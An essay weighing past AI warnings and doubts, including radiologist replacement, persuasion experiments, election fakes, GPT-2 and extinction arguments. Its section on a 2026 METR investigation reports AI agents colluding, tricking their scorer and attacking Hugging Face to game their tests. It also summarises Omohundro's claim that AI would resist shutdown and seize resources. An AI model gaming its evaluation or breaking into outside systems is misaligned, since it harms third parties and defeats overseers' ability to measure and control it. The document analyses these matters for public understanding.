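In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Ten years later the United States has about 10 percent more radiologists, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

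The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, says Hinton was within his expertise when he predicted that AI would read scans, but outside it when he gave advice about training doctors. AI did become useful for reading scans, but almost a decade later most programs still looked for a single condition in a single type of image. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that American public insurance programs pay for a reading only if a licensed doctor makes the final interpretation, and that AI has increased demand by making scans cheaper and faster.

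Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a weak defense, because his advice to stop training radiologists depended on the timing. If medical schools had followed it in 2016, the present shortage of radiologists would be worse. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but that is weaker evidence against Hinton, because technicians take the scans and he was talking about the doctors who read them.

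Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, arguing that because their work seemed especially exposed to AI, their survival should make everyone else more confident. But payment rules, malpractice law and an aging population protect radiologists in ways that don't apply to a junior programmer. In 1806, handloom weavers were well paid and power looms were few, so they too could have felt safe.

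### Other evidence about jobs

In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published a study of American payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Two months later, the Yale Budget Lab reported that the overall mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet was spreading, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared.

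Both findings can be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. The Stanford result resembles what happened to English bootmaking, which shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it. But both studies describe the effects of AI systems much weaker than today's, so they may be of little use for predicting the next few years.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, though a company might prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. He has since said that AI may also expand some kinds of work. His deadline is 2030, so it is too early to judge whether the warning was right.

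### Can chatbots change people's minds?

Unlike critics of radio, researchers studying AI persuasion have good experiments while the technology is still new. Two experiments from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people changed strangers' opinions on British political issues. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and earned bonuses for doing well. In typed conversations of about 14 minutes, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

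The AI won largely by writing more. It replied almost instantly, in nearly 300 words at a time, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at spotting its false claims.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what many critics fear, a company secretly slanting the chatbot people use every day. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero.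 A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed mostly because it had too few opportunities to persuade people. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and after five weeks they added features that encouraged discussion of the economy. Even so, the subject never came up in conversation for 40 percent of the group. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid, open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy.

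Their comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and such effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded by the same proportion, it would shrink from 0.36 standard deviations to about 0.05, not much more than the hidden campaign's 0.034. This is only a rough guess, because the two experiments covered different issues in different countries.

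Hidden slanting also works better when people raise the subject themselves. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favored it. Participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. A company that wanted to influence an election might therefore have more effect by slanting its chatbot's answers to people who ask how to vote than by bringing up politics with everyone else.

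On this evidence, critics are right that AI can be very persuasive, but nobody has shown that it changes many political opinions in ordinary use. Its effect may be similar in size to that of Berlusconi's television network, which moved the Italian vote by about a percentage point. A shift of that size would still matter in a close election, particularly if one company controlled a chatbot that most voters used.

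### Fake media in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The report mentioned AI and the many elections due in that period. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. American regulators soon ruled it illegal to call people using AI-generated voices without their consent, and twenty technology companies promised to fight deceptive election fakes.

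The feared surge in AI-generated misinformation did not occur in the 2024 elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation that its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but Narayanan and Kapoor independently reached a similar conclusion. They examined 78 political uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world. Half were not intended to deceive voters, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

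The precautions may have helped a little, but they were too weak to explain why so little happened, since anyone could still download the tools. The prediction that fakes would decide elections in 2024 therefore looks like a false alarm. The broader warning could still come true, because it had no date and fakes have since become more convincing.

### Mental harm from chatbots

Evidence about mental harm is at an earlier stage. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week.

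The number shows how many vulnerable people use chatbots, but not whether chatbots make them worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may find it easier to confide in a machine than in a person. Wertham's evidence about comics had the same weakness. To measure the harm, researchers need to compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots. If the result resembles the one for social media, the average harm will be small, but a minority will suffer badly.

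### GPT-2 and the danger of misuse

People who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of AI often cite GPT-2, a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would release only a small version because of "concerns about malicious applications". *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam as possible misuses. GPT-2 was weak by later standards and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

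OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November. By then, outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a longer company report, also described little misuse. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, the head of another AI institute, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted."

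Precaution is a weak explanation for why the warning about GPT-2 did not come true, though it is the usual defense of such warnings. OpenAI withheld the full model for only nine months. Anyone could then download it, and nobody has traced a major disinformation campaign to it.

People often say OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, which overstates the company's position. OpenAI called the decision to withhold it an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The company was looking ahead to more powerful systems. In August 2019 it said the problems with large models would grow over time, and in November it expected more misuse if the models' writing became more reliable.

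That expectation was sound. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from using its models, though none had attracted much of an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later reports of covert operations using AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2 but correctly predicted the kinds of misuse its successors would make possible, although nobody yet knows how much harm that misuse does.

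### Machines that follow instructions too literally

The oldest of these warnings has the best record. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote that a machine may pursue the purpose people gave it instead of the one they had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the country it was meant to defend. Wiener also warned that machines could act too fast for people to notice the mistake and stop them.

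Later researchers made the warning more specific. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal would behave harmfully unless its designers took care to prevent it. In a talk posted by Self-Aware Systems (2009), he said that a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, steal resources and try to break into other machines.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in an easy way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. They expected the problem to become more important as AI systems grew more capable and acted more independently.

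In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

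This is reward hacking much as Amodei and colleagues described it, but on a far larger scale than in their example of a cleaning robot. It also fits part of Omohundro's prediction, since the agents broke into another organization's computers to pursue an ordinary goal. But his example was a chess-playing machine, whereas these agents were already doing hacking exercises, so their method was less surprising. The investigation did not test whether they would have resisted being turned off.

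The inquiry also had limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and these were often unreliable. Their main findings are still well supported, because they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

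Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A less worried reader could reply that no one has reported lasting damage and that most of the agents stopped when their test runs ended. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, which is close to what Wiener feared.

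The harm done by such an incident may have little effect on how much the public learns from it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that helped campaigners change policy on other technologies. The accident at Three Mile Island did too little harm to measure, but it led to stricter rules, and American companies began no new nuclear plants for decades. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, yet it helped turn Europeans against genetically modified food. The list leaves out accidents that people ignored, so it can't show how often a warning sign leads to action.

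### Doubts about what AI can do

Skeptics who say that AI will never manage some task have a poor record. In 2019 an IBM debating system lost to a champion debater, and early systems of this kind could not match professionals. Anyone who concluded that winning arguments would remain a human skill was wrong by 2026, at least in typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each human was in their first two experiments, and none was reliably more persuasive than AI.

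As early as 1960, Wiener wrote that many people dismissed the dangers of machines because they assumed a machine could never do anything original. He countered that a checkers program could learn to beat the person who wrote it.

Skeptics who doubted that AI would quickly change the world outside the laboratory have done better. They were right that AI would not soon replace radiologists, and that self-driving cars would not be widely sold by about 2020, as companies had promised. It therefore matters whether a critic doubts what AI will be able to do or how quickly it will change the world. Evidence that AI will soon be able to do a job is weaker evidence that it will soon replace the people who do it.

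Here is how the main warnings and doubts score so far.

| Claim | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will exploit flaws in their instructions (1960, 2016) | AI agents repeatedly cheated on tests, and some attacked another company | Right |
| Radiologists will be unnecessary within ten years (2016) | There are more of them, and they are better paid | Wrong |
| People will misuse GPT-2 to deceive others (2019) | Little known misuse of GPT-2, more of later models | Wrong about GPT-2, right about later models |
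| Fake media will decide elections in 2024 | A few notorious fakes, and no sign that they changed a result | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| AI can't match expert debaters | It beat them in typed conversation | Wrong |
| Half of entry-level office jobs could go by 2030 (2025) | Fewer young people in some exposed occupations | Too early |
| AI will escape human control and kill everyone | It has not happened, and nobody could record it if it did | Impossible to score |

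The table lists well-known cases, so the share of warnings that came true is not a base rate. In these cases, the failed warnings said that a particular harm would arrive by a particular time or from a particular product, while the successful ones described how a type of system tends to behave. A proper count could test whether this pattern holds more widely. Predictions about how a type of system tends to behave are easier to get right, partly because they have no deadline.

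### What Mazur's signs suggest

Mazur found that past health warnings were more likely to be true if they reached the press as normal research from a recognized institution, and if the public was not already worried about similar dangers. Warnings about AI only partly meet these conditions.

Many present warnings about AI come from distinguished scientists. In 2023 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the statement was not research, and Mazur's sign was about how a warning arose. Hinton's advice about radiologists, given on stage, shows that a scientist's fame is little guarantee that he is right about something he has not studied. The METR investigation and the persuasion experiments are much closer to what Mazur had in mind. They describe what AI systems did,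 whereas warnings of mass unemployment or extinction are forecasts.

The timing of AI warnings counts against their credibility. People are worrying about AI's effects on jobs, children, elections and war all at once, so a new warning can attract attention more easily than it would in a calmer period. Heavy publicity should make little difference to a warning's credibility, since hyped warnings in Mazur's cases were right about as often as others.

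AI companies issue many of the warnings themselves, which DuPont did not do with CFCs. A company that calls its own product dangerous may be admitting something against its interest, but it may also be advertising the product's power or encouraging rules that keep out smaller rivals. Mazur's cases don't help distinguish these motives, so it is better to look at the evidence a company provides than to guess why it is issuing the warning.

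### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, set out a broader view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and contrast this with the idea of AI as a new intelligent species.

They argue that inventing a method is only the first step. Companies then have to build useful products, and people have to change their habits, workplaces and laws to fit them. The later steps are slow, especially where mistakes can kill, so society usually has time to respond. Radiology is a good example.

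They also doubt that a system that follows its instructions too literally would gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. Before anyone put it in charge of something important, it would have to perform well in less important work, where its faults would show. They recommend familiar protections, such as giving a system no more access than it needs, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may build AI, because these would concentrate it in a few companies or governments and leave everyone dependent on their competence.

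The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides of this argument. The agents' faults showed up during testing, before anyone put them in control of a power station, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents were able to harm an outside company during the test, and the ordinary protections failed at one of the world's leading AI developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies finding faults early and correcting them, so it will look much stronger if such incidents become rarer as AI improves, and weaker if they become more common.

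### The case that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think that if any company or country uses anything like present methods to build an AI system much more intelligent than people, everyone on Earth will die.

They point out that engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding how it does so. This training can produce aims the designers did not want. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, but humans invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superhuman system with strange aims would use the energy and materials that people need to live, and that people could not stop it. They don't claim to know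 how it would win, just as someone playing chess against the best computer can't predict its moves but can expect to lose.

The most important disagreement Yudkowsky and Soares have with Narayanan and Kapoor is about learning from mistakes. Engineers made reactors and aircraft safer by studying accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this won't work for superhuman AI, because methods that control a weaker system may fail on the first one powerful enough to defeat us, and nobody would get a second try. They therefore want an international treaty to stop anyone from building superhuman AI.

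This argument does not rely on the general record of warnings, so old false alarms hardly affect it, and critics have to say which step is wrong. Some doubt that training produces stable aims that would conflict with ours, and others doubt that intelligence alone would give a system enough power to overpower humanity. The incidents of 2026 support the first part of the argument, that training can produce behavior nobody wanted, but they don't show that a system could gain that much power.

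Another objection is that the conclusion depends on several uncertain steps. If there are five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent. Yudkowsky calls this way of arguing the "multiple-stage fallacy". He says people who break an event into stages tend to give each stage too low a probability and to forget other routes to the same result. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver used six stages to give Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Yudkowsky's warning about the method is fair, but one failed forecast doesn't show that the conclusion about AI is nearly certain. Even a 33 percent chance of extinction would justify drastic action, so a critic who wants to reject the treaty must either defend a much lower number or show that the treaty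 would not work.

### Why careful forecasters still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) examined why thoughtful people disagree so much about this risk. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some concerned about the risk and others skeptical. The concerned participants were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, while most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

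The concerned group's median estimate was a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. The skeptics' median was 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much toward the other.

Both the skeptics and the concerned group expected AI to outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100, so their disagreement was not mainly about whether AI would remain weak. The skeptics thought that change would come more gradually and that people would adapt. They also gave more weight to how rare such catastrophes are, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments about how powerful AI would behave.

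The researchers then looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to one of these top questions to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. The attack on Hugging Face does not answer the METR question, because the investigators were studying how agents cheated on a test, not whether they could survive on their own.

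The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The skeptics gave this a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent. Many of the skeptics, then, saw risks from AI but thought the worst dangers were further away, which would leave more time to deal with them.

In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters had also rated the danger from AI lower than experts did. When the institute checked some of that tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. But people who gave high estimates of extinction risk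 were no more or less accurate on the short-term questions than people who gave low ones.

That result should make everyone less confident about how soon powerful AI will arrive. It helps less in deciding whom to believe about extinction, because the skeptics in the 2024 study already expected powerful AI this century. But faster progress gives people less time to adapt, and the skeptics were relying on that time.
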